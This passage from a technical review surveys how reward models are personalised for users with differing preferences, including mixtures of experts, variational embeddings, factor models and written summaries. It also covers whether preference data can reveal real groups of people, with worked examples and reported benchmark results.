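On RPR, about three quarters of the improvement came from having several heads, before the router adapted to anything, while on HelpSteer2 all of the improvement came from the router. The single model's poor result on RPR is also partly due to its small training set of 5,800 comparisons. A single model trained on about 700,000 comparisons scored 80.0% on RPR, and MiCRo trained on the same data scored 81.1%.

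The gains are modest and concern qualities of text more than differences between people. The "users" in the test are written criteria that the router reads. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real users often leave their intentions implicit.

MiCRo is a mixture of experts, but in these experiments it doesn't model any user's mixed membership, because it makes identical predictions for any two people who send the same message with the same context. It could model mixed membership if the context included the user's history, which its design allows.

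### Routers that read the user

By contrast, the router in *MoF* (Park, 2026) takes a user's history as input, but not the current request, so that the weights reflect lasting preferences. It compresses the history into a list of numbers, most of them zero, and uses the list to weight a set of shared scoring heads, which Park calls facets. The final score is a weighted average of the scores from the few facets with the largest weights (three in the tests that varied the number of heads).

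MoF works with language models that a developer can use but not modify. One set of facets selects which items from the user's history to show the model. The model then writes several candidate replies, and another set of facets selects the one that best suits the user. MoF needs no fitting for a new user, because the router can process any user's history.

Park trained MoF on 100 users and tested it on tasks such as predicting which tag someone would give a film. On that task, MoF was correct 62.7% of the time, compared with 59.3% for a system with a separate scoring head for each user. With one facet instead of several, MoF was correct 60.7% of the time. The test used three samples of 50 users, and the reported percentages all fit a total of 150 questions. If that was the total, using several facets produced only three more correct answers than using one.

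In a larger test on 1,000 new users, MoF got 57.7% of tags right, compared with 50.8% for the best method that only added relevant past items to the prompt. This is good evidence that the whole system works for people it hasn't seen, but Park did not run a single-facet version on this group, so it is uncertain how much blending contributed.

*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) applies the mixture within the language model. It first computes an embedding for each user from a network that links users to the replies they liked or disliked. It then adjusts the language model with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. All users share one adapter, and a router uses each user's embedding to choose among eight others.

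CoPL's router keeps only the top adapter at each layer of the language model, so within any one layer CoPL is close to hard assignment. But the router selects separately at each layer, so two users who share an adapter at one layer may have different ones at the next. Choi and colleagues found no significant difference when they kept several adapters per layer.

The researchers simulated 10,000 users in four groups, with 16 comparisons from each user. CoPL predicted 62.6% of choices on new pairs, against 57.0% for PAL and 56.2% for a pooled model. Almost all of CoPL's advantage came from the embeddings. Its accuracy fell to 56.8% when the researchers replaced the network-based embeddings with ones learned separately for each user, but only to 62.3% when they removed the mixture of adapters. PAL beat the pooled model only slightly, far short of its success on summary length, probably because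 honesty or helpfulness is much harder to detect in a reply than length.

| System | What sets the weights | What it blends | How it handles a new user |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | The user's past choices | Ideal points or scores | Fits K weights to a few choices |
| MiCRo | The prompt and any stated context | Choice probabilities | Reads the context |
| MoF | The user's history | Scores | Reads the history |
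| CoPL | The user's embedding | Adapters, usually one per layer | Averages the embeddings of similar users |

### Blending scores and blending probabilities

Identical membership weights can produce different predictions, depending on what the system averages. For the user in the earlier three-prototype example, averaging the scores, as PAL-B does, gave a 35% chance of picking the frank reply on family questions. MiCRo would instead turn each prototype's score into a probability and then average the probabilities, using her weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3:

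0.2 × 88% + 0.5 × 12% + 0.3 × 50% = 39%

A gap of four percentage points hardly matters, but the gap can be much larger when one prototype has very strong preferences. Suppose a user has a weight of 0.3 on a prototype that scores the frank reply at +8 and 0.7 on one that scores it at −2. The average score is +1, so the first method predicts that the user picks the frank reply 73% of the time, while the second predicts 38%. An assistant that sends the reply the user is more likely to pick would send the frank reply under the first method and the gentle one under the second.

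Averaging prototypes' probabilities limits each prototype's contribution to its own weight, however strong its preference, whereas averaging their scores lets an intense preference outweigh a larger share of mild ones. Averaging probabilities suits someone who answers from one perspective at a time, as in the grade-of-membership model, while averaging scores suits someone who weighs all their considerations at once. Averaging scores seems to better describe a person with a strong religious objection to some kinds of reply, because the objection would presumably apply every time rather than in, say, 30% of cases.

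Averaging probabilities also complicates the next stage of training, which usually requires a score for each reply. Suppose three equally weighted prototypes have firm preferences and rank three replies as ABC, BCA and CAB. The blend then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each about two thirds of the time. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle. Blending scores instead of probabilities always gives a consistent ranking.

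### Where these models fail

Routers tend to collapse onto one expert. An expert that does slightly better early in training gets more weight, learns more from the data and improves further, while the others stay almost untrained. Choi and colleagues took no special measures to prevent this, and some of their adapters remained inactive. In MiCRo, Shen and colleagues add a term to the training objective that favours even weights. This keeps all the heads in use but also pulls the weights towards equality where one head should dominate. MiCRo's first-stage weights therefore partly reflect that term and are not a clean measure of how many people hold each preference.

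Prototypes may also lack a clear meaning. Park grouped users by their facet weights and looked for themes in the films they had tagged. One group's characteristic phrases covered opposition to the Nazis, a young prince in danger and *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Park interprets this as a taste for character-centred drama, but a reader could find a theme in many such lists. (Even a prototype with a clear theme may not correspond to a real group, because different sets of prototypes can sometimes fit the same data.)

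Unlabelled prototypes are also a safety problem, because a reward head trained on pooled choices might learn to favour harmful replies if some annotators did. Shen and colleagues suggest testing each head on safety datasets and switching off any that scores unsafe replies highly. A blend of individually acceptable heads could still behave badly on prompts that the tests didn't cover.

Some users fall outside the range the prototypes span. If the frankest prototype scores frank replies at +2 and a user's true score is +4, the best fit puts all the weight on that prototype. It then predicts an 88% chance that the user prefers the frank reply, when the true chance is 98%. This error is mild because the assistant would still choose the right reply.

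Blending prototypes works worse for users with unusual combinations of preferences. Suppose one prototype likes frank, casual replies and the other likes gentle, formal ones, with equal strength. For a user who wants frank, formal replies, any weight that makes the predictions more formal also makes them gentler. No blend of the two can get both preferences right, however many choices the user supplies. A third prototype would solve the problem if enough people in the training data shared this combination. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of PAL and propose learning new prototypes as new users arrive, but leave that to future work.

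## How do continuous embeddings describe a user without groups?

A continuous embedding represents each user as a point in a space, instead of limiting them to mixtures of fixed groups. Someone who wants frank, formal replies can therefore have their own point even if nobody else in the data wants that combination, as long as the reward model has learned to detect both qualities. Finding that point is difficult because the system must infer it from the user's past choices, which are usually few.

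### Variational preference learning

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced VPL in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. An encoder reads a few of the user's past comparisons and outputs a bell-shaped probability distribution over a hidden vector, z. A reward model then takes a prompt, a reply and a z drawn from that distribution, and returns a score. Training uses no labels for what z means or which users are alike.

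Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to maximise

E[log P(chosen reply over rejected reply | z)] − β · KL(q(z | the user's choices) ‖ p(z))

Here q is the encoder's output distribution. The prior, p, is a standard bell curve centred on zero, representing a user the system has no data on. The first term rises with the probability that the reward model gives to the replies the user chose, so training pushes the encoder to put useful information into z.

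The second term penalizes that information. KL measures how far q is from the prior, and β sets the weight of the penalty. In one dimension, if q has mean m and standard deviation s, then KL is ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²). An encoder that outputs the prior for everyone has a KL of 0, while one that places a user at m = 2 with s = 0.5 has a KL of about 2.3 for that user. The penalty discourages the encoder from memorising each user's choices as a precise private location. It also keeps users in the same general region, so a new user is likely to land somewhere the reward model can handle.

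Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users because no large dataset of varied real users existed. Each simulated user was assigned either helpfulness or honesty and always picked the reply that GPT-4 had scored higher on that quality. With these two types of user, VPL on GPT-2 predicted 75% of choices and a pooled model predicted 50%. With four types, the figures were 61% and 53%. The researchers had removed the pairs on which all users agreed, which left few choices that the pooled model could reliably predict.

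Later tests on the same kinds of simulated user found almost none of this gain. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026), VPL scored 62.4% and a pooled model 62.3%, with two types of user and a small Llama 3 model. In *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025), the scores were 58.4% and 58.1% with a small Qwen model. Two of VPL's creators worked on the second paper and the team used the original code, so a careless re-implementation is unlikely to explain the missing gain.

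Kim and Kim trace part of the problem to posterior collapse, in which the encoder outputs the same distribution for everyone and the reward model ignores z. The reward model can predict many choices from the text alone, and noisy choices provide little training signal for using z. Once the reward model ignores z, the encoder can improve the objective only by reducing the KL penalty to zero. With four types of user, this happened at every value of β they tried, and VPL matched the pooled model's accuracy of about 57%.

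They also found a simple way to detect collapse by swapping the chosen and rejected replies in all of a user's comparisons. A working encoder places the resulting opposite user at roughly the mirror image of the original, while a collapsed one gives both the same position. Kim and Kim added this mirror property to the training objective and made two changes to the model, and accuracy with four types rose to about 62%. With two types, the gain was only about one point. VPL's vector was still active at some settings with two types, but VPL did no better than the pooled model, so avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee useful personalisation.

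### Rewards built from shared parts

A factor model is a simpler kind of embedding. It gives user u the reward

rᵤ(reply) = w₁φ₁(reply) + w₂φ₂(reply) + … + w_Kφ_K(reply)

All users share the base rewards φ, and each user has their own weights w. During training, the system learns both from many people's comparisons. For a new user, it fits only the weights, as PAL does.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) present factor models called LoRe and PReF. They differ in that LoRe's weights must be non-negative and add up to one, while PReF's can be any numbers.

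Suppose a single base reward scores a frank reply at +1 and a gentle one at −1. One user picks frank replies 88% of the time, and another picks gentle ones 88% of the time. PReF can give the first user a weight of +1 and the second a weight of −1. The frank reply then scores 2 points higher than the gentle one for the first user and 2 points lower for the second, which reproduces both percentages.

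LoRe can't represent this pair of users with one base reward. Its weights must sum to one, so a single weight is always 1 and both users get the same predictions. The best fit to their combined choices is 50% for each. Dropping the requirement wouldn't help, because a positive weight can strengthen or weaken a preference about frankness but can't reverse it.

LoRe can solve the problem with a second base reward that scores gentle replies at +1 and frank ones at −1. The weights are then (1, 0) for the first user, (0, 1) for the second and (0.5, 0.5) for someone indifferent. This is mixed membership with a frank prototype and a gentle prototype. (PAL's second version has the same form.)

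Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, observed this effect with 60 simulated users who often disagreed about the same replies. With one base reward, LoRe predicted 51% of choices and a model with signed weights predicted 89%. With two base rewards, LoRe also predicted 89%.

Non-negative weights can represent every user, but they may require prototypes that resemble nobody. Suppose each user wants frankness at +1 or −1 and formality at +1 or −1, and all four combinations occur. Mixing three prototypes at (−1, −1), (3, −1) and (−1, 3) can reproduce all four. For instance, equal shares of the last two give (1, 1), a user who wants frank, formal replies. But no user wants either trait at +3. If training settled on these prototypes, describing them as groups of people would be a mistake.

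LoRe's published results are unreliable. Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe reached 71.0% accuracy on the PRISM dataset, against 62.5% for a pooled model. In PRISM, about 1,500 people from 75 countries judged replies from 21 language models. Eldagla and colleagues, citing correspondence with the LoRe team, report that a bug in the released preprocessing code affected the published accuracies. The code stored each chosen reply as plain text and each rejected reply as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks to the rejected replies, so a model could identify them without learning anything about the user. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected the formatting, LoRe's accuracy in their replication fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the general reward model it started from.

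### Choosing what to ask a new user

Because a factor model has only a few weights to find, it can work out which question would tell it most about them. PReF refits the user's weights after each answer, then looks for the pair of replies whose outcome is most uncertain given what it still doesn't know. If φ now stands for the differences between two replies' base scores, the uncertainty is proportional to

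√(φᵀ H⁻¹ φ), where H = Σ p(1 − p) φφᵀ + βI

The sum runs over the questions the user has already answered. For each question, p is the probability, under the current weights, that the user picks the first reply. In PReF, β is the strength of a penalty that keeps the weights small, and I is the identity matrix. The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and it approaches zero as the answer becomes more predictable, so questions with predictable answers add little to H.

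Suppose a user has answered eight questions, and the answers split evenly. In each question, the two replies differed by one point in frankness and not at all in length. With β = 1, H is 1 + 8 × 0.25 = 3 for frankness and still 1 for length. Another frankness question would have an uncertainty of √(1/3), or about 0.58, and a length question would have 1, so PReF asks about length. It then generates two new replies that differ as much as possible in length.

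With simulated answers, selecting questions this way took 15 questions to reach the accuracy that random selection reached with more than 40. VPL can also select questions, because its encoder outputs a distribution whose spread shows what remains unknown about the user. Poddar and colleagues found that this selection halved the number of questions needed in simulated robot tasks.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with earlier methods on 84 simulated users, each with two traits, such as liking short replies or formal ones. A language model played the users and judged the results. The table shows how often the personalised replies beat unpersonalised ones after the user had answered 5, 10 or 20 questions.

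| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

VPL does as well as PReF after five answers but stops improving after ten. PReF solves a new fitting problem for each user, and the solution gets more precise as answers arrive. VPL passes the answers through an encoder that stays fixed after training and may not make good use of a longer history.

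PReF was also tested in a small study with 28 volunteers. The researchers learned each volunteer's weights from 15 comparisons, then showed them 15 pairs of replies, each with one reply from GPT-4o and a version of it tailored to that volunteer. The volunteers chose the tailored reply 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is encouraging, especially because the base rewards came entirely from simulated users. But the volunteers never saw replies tailored to somebody else, so some of the advantage may come from changes that most people would have liked.

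Learning the base rewards is harder than fitting a new user's weights because PReF needs many people to judge the same pairs of replies, and few datasets have this overlap. PRISM's participants each had their own conversations, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to supply 50 judgments per prompt. Their PRISM results therefore describe simulated preferences, although the prompts came from real people.

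### Keeping track of uncertainty

LoRe gives each user a single set of weights, whether it has seen three choices or three hundred. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, combine a factor model with VPL's idea of representing each user as a distribution. Their method, VRF, works in four steps:

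1. An encoder turns each of the user's comparisons into a bell curve over a shared preference space.
2. VRF multiplies the curves together to get one distribution for the user. Narrower curves count for more, and the result gets narrower with every comparison.
3. Each base reward has its own bell curve in the same space. VRF measures the distance from the user's curve to each of these, comparing both their centres and their widths, and converts the distances into weights. Closer base rewards get larger weights, and the weights add up to one.
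4. VRF predicts the user's choice from the weighted average of the base rewards, but moves the prediction towards 50% when the base rewards disagree.

If μ is the weighted average of the score gaps and v is their weighted variance, the last step gives

P(user picks the first reply) ≈ σ(μ / √(1 + πv/8))

where σ is the logistic function. Take the earlier user with a blend of 70% A and 30% B, whose average score of +0.8 for the frank reply gave a 69% chance of picking it. The variance v is 3.36, so VRF lowers the prediction to 63%.

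This adjustment doesn't distinguish a person with mixed values from an uncertain estimate of someone's values. The variance v depends only on the weights and the base rewards, so VRF makes the same correction for a 70/30 blend estimated from little data as for one supported by a long history. Contradictory choices can also make the estimate look more certain, because multiplying bell curves produces a narrower curve even when their centres are far apart.

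VRF's gains over a pooled model are large on simulated users but small on real ones. On PersonalLLM, a dataset of simulated users, VRF predicted 95.3% of choices in the setting where users differed most, compared with 90.4% for the pooled model. Those users were blends of ten existing reward models with weights that added up to one, which is exactly the structure VRF assumes. With real people, VRF scored 61.8% on PRISM against 60.1% for the pooled model, and 62.9% against 60.9% on comparisons of Reddit summaries. LoRe, which Lee and colleagues retrained for the comparison, scored 60.0% on PRISM.

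VRF's probabilities were more trustworthy on PRISM, where the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 8.4 percentage points to 2.7. Better probabilities could matter more than the small gain in accuracy if an assistant uses them to decide when to ask the user a question. On the Reddit summaries, the gap shrank with 100 comparisons per training user but grew slightly with 150.

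### Descriptions a person can read

Users can check or contest almost nothing in an embedding. In the comparison by Nam and colleagues, VPL described each user with 512 numbers, and a user would have no sensible basis for objecting to any one of them. A factor model uses far fewer numbers, but if the weights are signed, even these have no fixed meaning. For example, a weight of 1 on frankness and 0 on formality makes the same predictions as weights of 0.5 and 0.5 on "frankness plus formality" and "frankness minus formality". Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name PReF's dimensions from the replies that scored highest and lowest on each. Its labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", resembled the traits they had given their simulated users, but real users have no assigned traits to check the labels against.

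Nam and colleagues' method, PLUS, replaces the numbers with a short written summary of the user. A language model writes the summary from the user's past conversations, and a reward model takes it as input along with each reply. The two models train together. The reward model learns to predict choices from the current summaries, while reinforcement learning rewards the summariser when its text helps the reward model assign a high probability to the reply the user chose.

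Without this training, a summariser often records the wrong things. For a simulated user who preferred replies about cats to replies about dogs, an untrained summariser wrote that the user liked short, factual information, while the trained one identified the interest in cats. In a test with two types of simulated user, one valuing helpfulness and the other honesty, PLUS predicted 69.4% of choices, while VPL and the pooled model each predicted about 58%. Using summaries from GPT-4o, a much stronger model without this training, gave only 59.3%, even with a larger reward model.

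Text also generalised better to new subjects. Nam and colleagues trained several systems on simulated users who preferred cats or dogs, then tested them on users who preferred birds or rabbits. PLUS was right 94% of the time, a reward model with the raw history in its prompt was right 73% of the time, and VPL did no better than guessing. The summariser had apparently learned to look for a user's favourite animal, while VPL had learned to tell cat lovers from dog lovers.

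On PRISM's real users, PLUS scored 62.9% and the pooled model 59.8%, but PLUS did poorly on people who were not in the training data. Its summaries still seemed useful to other models. When GPT-4o was given a new user's summary, its replies won 72% of comparisons against its default replies. However, the judge was a reward model that was given the users' survey answers about what they wanted from an assistant, and the users never saw the replies.

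A readable summary could let users appeal in a way that a cluster label doesn't. A user could delete "prefers short answers", and the reward model would immediately receive a different description. Nam and colleagues suggest letting users edit their summaries but haven't tested this. An edit might not do what the user expects, because summaries are trained to help the reward model predict choices, whether or not the user would call them accurate. A summary can also reveal sensitive information more plainly than a vector does, and the researchers recommend removing it before training.

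### Sparse data and the pull of the majority

Real users supply very little data. In the version of PRISM that Bose and colleagues used, each person had about four training comparisons. Four choices between two replies can distinguish at most 16 kinds of user, however many numbers the embedding contains. Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than six base rewards, even though each simulated user answered 40 questions, about ten times as many as a typical PRISM user.

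When a user has little history, the model has to rely on assumptions about what people are usually like. In VPL, the KL penalty pulls that user's embedding towards the centre of the space. VRF's version of the penalty pulls it towards the nearest common patterns instead, which seems to help. For new PRISM users with a single past comparison, VRF was 1.9 percentage points more accurate than PAL, the best of the alternatives tested. But someone with rare tastes gets the same starting assumptions as everyone else and needs more data than most people to overcome them.

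Supplying the missing information directly doesn't always solve this. *PrefMoE* (Lyu, Zhang and van de Weijer, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images for particular users, such as which of several activities a user would prefer. The models were given each user's preferences as text and trained on those users' answers, yet they often gave the most popular answer, such as yoga, to people who preferred something else. The paper calls this group preference collapse. It counts an error as collapse only if the user wouldn't accept the answer and the answer moves towards a more popular preference, which separates a pull towards the majority from ordinary mistakes.

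PrefMoE is a system designed to address two possible problems. Common preferences can drown out rare ones while the model learns to represent users, and the model can represent a user well but still fail to use the relevant preference when it answers. PrefMoE stores a shared average for each area of life, such as travel or fashion, plus a personal offset for each user. Training gives extra weight to users with rarer preferences, and a router uses the question to decide which areas matter.

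On a benchmark with 50 user profiles, ordinary fine-tuning of LLaVA-1.5 gave 44% accuracy on preference questions and a 34% collapse rate. PrefMoE raised accuracy to 67% and cut the collapse rate to 12%. Nobody has yet shown that reward models for text fail in the same way, but if they do, a user of a method such as PLUS could confirm that every line of a summary is correct and still receive the majority's answer.

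## Can preference data reveal whether people fall into groups?

A system that sorts users into groups puts everyone in a group, whether or not the population is divided. Data can reveal a real division only if the model describing it is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of the available kind would distinguish it from rival models. The most common kind of preference data records one choice per anonymous person, which is usually not enough to make that distinction.

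### Three populations with the same average

Suppose people choose between a frank reply, A, and a gentle reply, B. In a divided population, half the people pick A 90% of the time and the other half pick it 10% of the time. In an indifferent population, everyone picks A 50% of the time. If each person answers only once, A receives half the choices on average in both populations, so surveying more people cannot distinguish them.

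Asking each person two comparable questions distinguishes a divided population from an indifferent one. Members of either group in the divided population give the same answer twice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, compared with 50% for indifferent people.

In a third population, everyone picks A 90% of the time at work and 10% of the time at home. When asked two questions about work, people agree with themselves 82% of the time, as in the divided population. But when asked one question about work and one about home, they agree with themselves only 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), whereas people in fixed groups would still do so 82% of the time.

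| Population | Share picking A | Self-agreement within a context | Self-agreement across contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Indifferent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Context-dependent | 50% (90% at work, 10% at home) | 82% | 18% |

The researcher also has to record the context of each question. If questions about work and home are mixed at random without labels, self-agreement in the third population averages 50%, the same as if everyone were indifferent. With labels, one answer per person is enough to identify this population, because 90% of people pick A at work. But if half the people wanted frankness only at work and the other half only at home, each context would show a 50% split, and the researcher would have to link each person's answers across contexts to see the pattern.

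Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of the comparison between groups and indifference. They code the two answers as +1 and −1 and measure stable disagreement by τ, the variance across people of each person's average answer. Then

P(two different people disagree) − P(one person disagrees with themselves) = τ / 2

In the divided population, this is 50% − 18% = 32%, so τ is 0.64. In the indifferent population, τ is zero.

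Saravanan and colleagues also consider people who would rather choose neither reply. When forced to choose, these people look like anyone else who picks at random. Repeating the question doesn't distinguish them, but offering a "neither" option does. The cause matters because a developer should average out noise, personalise for stable differences, and ask for more information when people have no clear preference. When the researchers simulated all three situations with identical single-answer data, a rule using only that data chose the right response little more often than guessing would. Only the combination of repeated questions and a "neither" option reliably identified the right response.

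Repeated questions work only if people answer afresh each time. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which makes an indifferent person look committed. A high τ may also have causes other than values, since two annotators who understand the instructions differently will keep disagreeing too.

### How many answers each person must give

Asking each person the same question twice can show that people differ, but it doesn't determine what the groups are. A model with two groups has three unknowns for a single question: the size of one group and each group's probability of picking A. Two answers per person measure only the overall share picking A and how often people repeat their answer. For example, if half of people picked A 90% of the time and the other half picked it 10% of the time, the overall share would be 50% and self-agreement would be 82%. Both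 figures would be about the same if 40% of people picked A 99% of the time and the other 60% picked it 17% of the time.

A third answer from each person separates this population from the original one, because about 39% of its members would pick A all three times, compared with 36.5% in the original. *Identifying Behavioral Types*, a 2026 economics paper, similarly shows that for larger numbers of types, under certain conditions, three choice occasions per person are almost always enough to recover both how each type chooses and how common it is.

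That result assumes that types exist. Suppose instead that there are no groups, and people's chances of picking A are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Self-agreement is then 67%, the same figure as for two equal groups where one picks A 79% of the time and the other 21%. Telling these two populations apart takes at least four answers per person. With ten answers each, about 9% of people on the continuum would split five to five, against 3% of people in the two groups. Among 500 users, that is roughly 45 people versus 16.

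Even then, the data rule out only a two-group model. Six suitably chosen groups would produce every pattern of ten answers exactly as often as the continuum does. Because a large enough number of groups can always match a continuum, it is more useful to test whether a few groups explain people's choices as well as a continuum does.

### What rankings and three-way choices add

Collecting several answers per person is expensive, so researchers have asked what they could learn from one answer per person if the questions were richer. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) starts from a population in which half the users have exactly the opposite preferences of the other half. Users then split 50–50 on every pair of replies, however many pairs the developer tests.

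A choice among three replies distinguishes two opposed groups from indifferent people, because the groups rarely pick the middle option. Suppose one group scores a frank reply at +2, a neutral one at 0 and a gentle one at −2, and a second group of equal size reverses these scores. Under the three-way version of the Bradley-Terry model, each group picks its favourite 87% of the time and the neutral reply 12% of the time. Together they pick frank 44%, neutral 12% and gentle 44% of the time, while indifferent people would pick each a third of the time.

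Chidambaram and colleagues generalize this using a theorem from economics, published by Jeremy Fox and colleagues in 2012. If each of infinitely many users makes one choice among three or more options, those choices are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences, whether it consists of groups or a continuum. The theorem assumes that a reply's score is a weighted sum of known features, that those features vary enough, and that users' preferences don't affect which replies they see.

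But one choice per person, however many options it includes, cannot show whether preferences are stable. If everyone switched at random between the two groups' tastes each time they chose, with odds matching the groups' sizes, the three percentages would not change. Three-way choices identify the mix of preferences at the moment of choosing, but only repeated answers from the same people show whether each person's preference persists.

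The benefit was also modest in simulation. Chidambaram and colleagues created three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and gave each simulated user a single choice between phrases. Their method, EM-DPO, trains one language model per type by soft expectation-maximisation. For the two opposite personalities, its accuracy was 52% and 55% with two-way choices, and 58% for both with three-way choices. Models trained with the true personalities as labels reached 76% and 77%. Chidambaram and colleagues think real preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum, and they treat types as a convenient approximation.

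Pairwise choices from anonymous people can sometimes reveal groups. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove that these choices almost always identify a mixture of two Bradley-Terry groups if everyone compares items from the same set of at least five. With five items, each group has four free scores, because only differences between scores matter, and the size of one group brings the total to nine unknowns. Five items form ten pairs, which give ten known percentages. Four items are too few because they form only six pairs and leave seven unknowns.

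"Almost always" here refers to generic identifiability. A mixture is strictly identifiable if every possible set of groups can be recovered, apart from the arbitrary choice of which to call group 1. It is generically identifiable if a randomly drawn set of groups has zero probability of being an exception, as *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) explains. Two equal groups with opposite preferences are such an exception. Real populations are unlikely to be exactly like that, but they may be close. If the groups' sizes are 52% and 48% and each picks its favourite 88% of the time, the larger group's favourite wins 51.5% of choices, which looks very much like near-indifference.

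Full rankings carry more information because they link several of one person's preferences. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by treating each ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks a favourite from all the items, then from those that remain, and so on. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proves that a mixture of k groups ranking m items is not strictly identifiable when m ≤ 2k − 1. Two groups therefore require at least four items, and four are enough. With six or more items, generic identifiability holds for up to ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! groups. For ten items, strict identifiability fails for six or more groups, but generic identifiability holds for up to 24.

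Zhao and colleagues apply this to a study that had found four voting blocs in an Irish election with five candidates. Neither guarantee covers four groups and five candidates, so a different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well. For two groups, *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves that each person's top three in order can be enough, instead of a full ranking.

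A developer who wants only the population's average preference may not need to find groups. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that anonymous pairwise choices cannot in general reveal even how users rank the replies on average. But *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that if users' scores are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority's choice on each pair matches the average preference. In the paper's simulations, a training method based on this result disagreed with the average preference on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for standard training.

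### MoPLEx: longer rankings for language models

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the results on rankings to language models. In its example, half the people rank four replies ABCD and the other half rank them BADC. If each person ranks only three of the replies, the data look the same as if the two groups' rankings were ABDC and BACD. These shorter rankings show that people disagree about A versus B and about C versus D, but not whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D.

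Most preference datasets contain only two to four ranked replies per prompt. MoPLEx uses a language model to generate more replies and places them all below the ones people ranked. It then fits a mixture of Plackett-Luce models, also by soft expectation-maximisation. To save computation, it calculates exact scores for a few replies and approximates the rest.

Li and colleagues tested whether MoPLEx could recover known groups. In UltraFeedback, the groups were four criteria for rating replies, including honesty and helpfulness. In PERSONA, they were 12 demographic profiles.

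| | UltraFeedback | PERSONA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct group, best earlier mixture method | 27.2% | 19.6% |
| Correct group, MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% |
| Correct order of two replies, best single model | 63.3% | 57.7% |
| Correct order of two replies, MoPLEx | 75.0% | 76.4% |

These gains are large, but the longer rankings may not explain them. Nobody judged the generated replies, so they add no information about any person. Li and colleagues prove that longer lists make groups identifiable, but the proof uses the probability that each group ranks a generated reply first, and MoPLEx always ranks those replies last. The generated replies evidently help, since accuracy at ordering pairs in UltraFeedback fell from 75.0% to 70.7% without them. They may serve as extra examples of poor replies.

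The PERSONA result is also hard to explain by preferences alone. Each PERSONA ranking is a single choice between two replies, so for any given pair, a method can guess at most two of the 12 profiles, one for each choice. If every profile were equally likely to face each pair, no method could identify the right one more than 2/12 (17%) of the time. The 57% result suggests that the prompts themselves revealed which profile was answering.

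### Why clustering always returns clusters

Tests like these use data with groups that researchers built in. With data from real users, a clustering algorithm will return as many groups as the analyst requests. If users' chances of picking a frank reply are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the popular k-means algorithm with two clusters splits them at 50%, producing groups that average 25% and 75%. These groups account for three quarters of the variance between users, even though users at 49% and 51% are almost the same.

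Analysts often check whether the same clusters reappear when they resample the data. Clusters that change between samples are suspect, but stable ones may not be real either. With enough users, k-means would divide an even spread of preferences at about the 50% mark every time, even though the spread contains no separate groups.

A better test compares a model with groups to a model without them. The analyst fits both to part of each person's answers, then calculates how probable each model makes the remaining answers, a measure called held-out likelihood. If the group model scores higher than a pooled model, which assumes everyone has the same preferences, that shows only that people differ. To support the existence of groups, a model with a few groups has to score higher than a model of similar complexity in which preferences vary continuously. Even then, the group model can score higher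 when no groups exist if the continuous model assumes the wrong shape for that variation.

Psychologists test for groups with taxometric methods, which Paul Meehl and colleagues developed to find out whether traits and disorders are categories or matters of degree. One of these methods requires three measures of the same trait, such as three sets of questions about frankness. The analyst sorts people by the first measure, divides them into slices, and calculates how strongly the other two measures vary together within each slice. If there are two groups, each slice near the ends contains mostly one group, so the other two measures are nearly unrelated there. Slices in the middle mix both groups, so the relationship is strongest there. If the trait is a continuum, the relationship is about equally strong in every slice. Analysts now usually simulate both kinds of data and check which produces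 a pattern closer to the real one.

The results mostly favour continuous dimensions over categories. In 2012, Nick Haslam, Elise Holland and Peter Kuppens reviewed 311 findings from 177 articles. About 39% supported categories, but stronger studies did so much less often. After adjusting for study quality and other factors, the reviewers estimated the true figure at 14%. A 2020 meta-analysis by Haslam and colleagues covered 317 findings that used simulated comparison data, and five times as many supported dimensions as supported categories.

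Most of this research concerns personality and mental disorders, so it is only indirect evidence about values or preferences between chatbot replies. Still, it is a good reason to expect a continuum at first and to ask for strong evidence before treating clusters of users as real types. Groups can still be a useful approximation, as age bands are even though age is continuous.

### Basis directions can be rotated

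The axes of a continuous model should be interpreted with the same caution. In a factor model with signed weights, blends of frankness and formality can replace the two original axes without changing any prediction. Replacing the base rewards φ with Mφ and the user's weights w with (Mᵀ)⁻¹w leaves the score w · φ unchanged for any invertible matrix M. If M is a rotation, the usual penalty for large weights also stays the same in total, so it doesn't determine which axes are the "real" ones.

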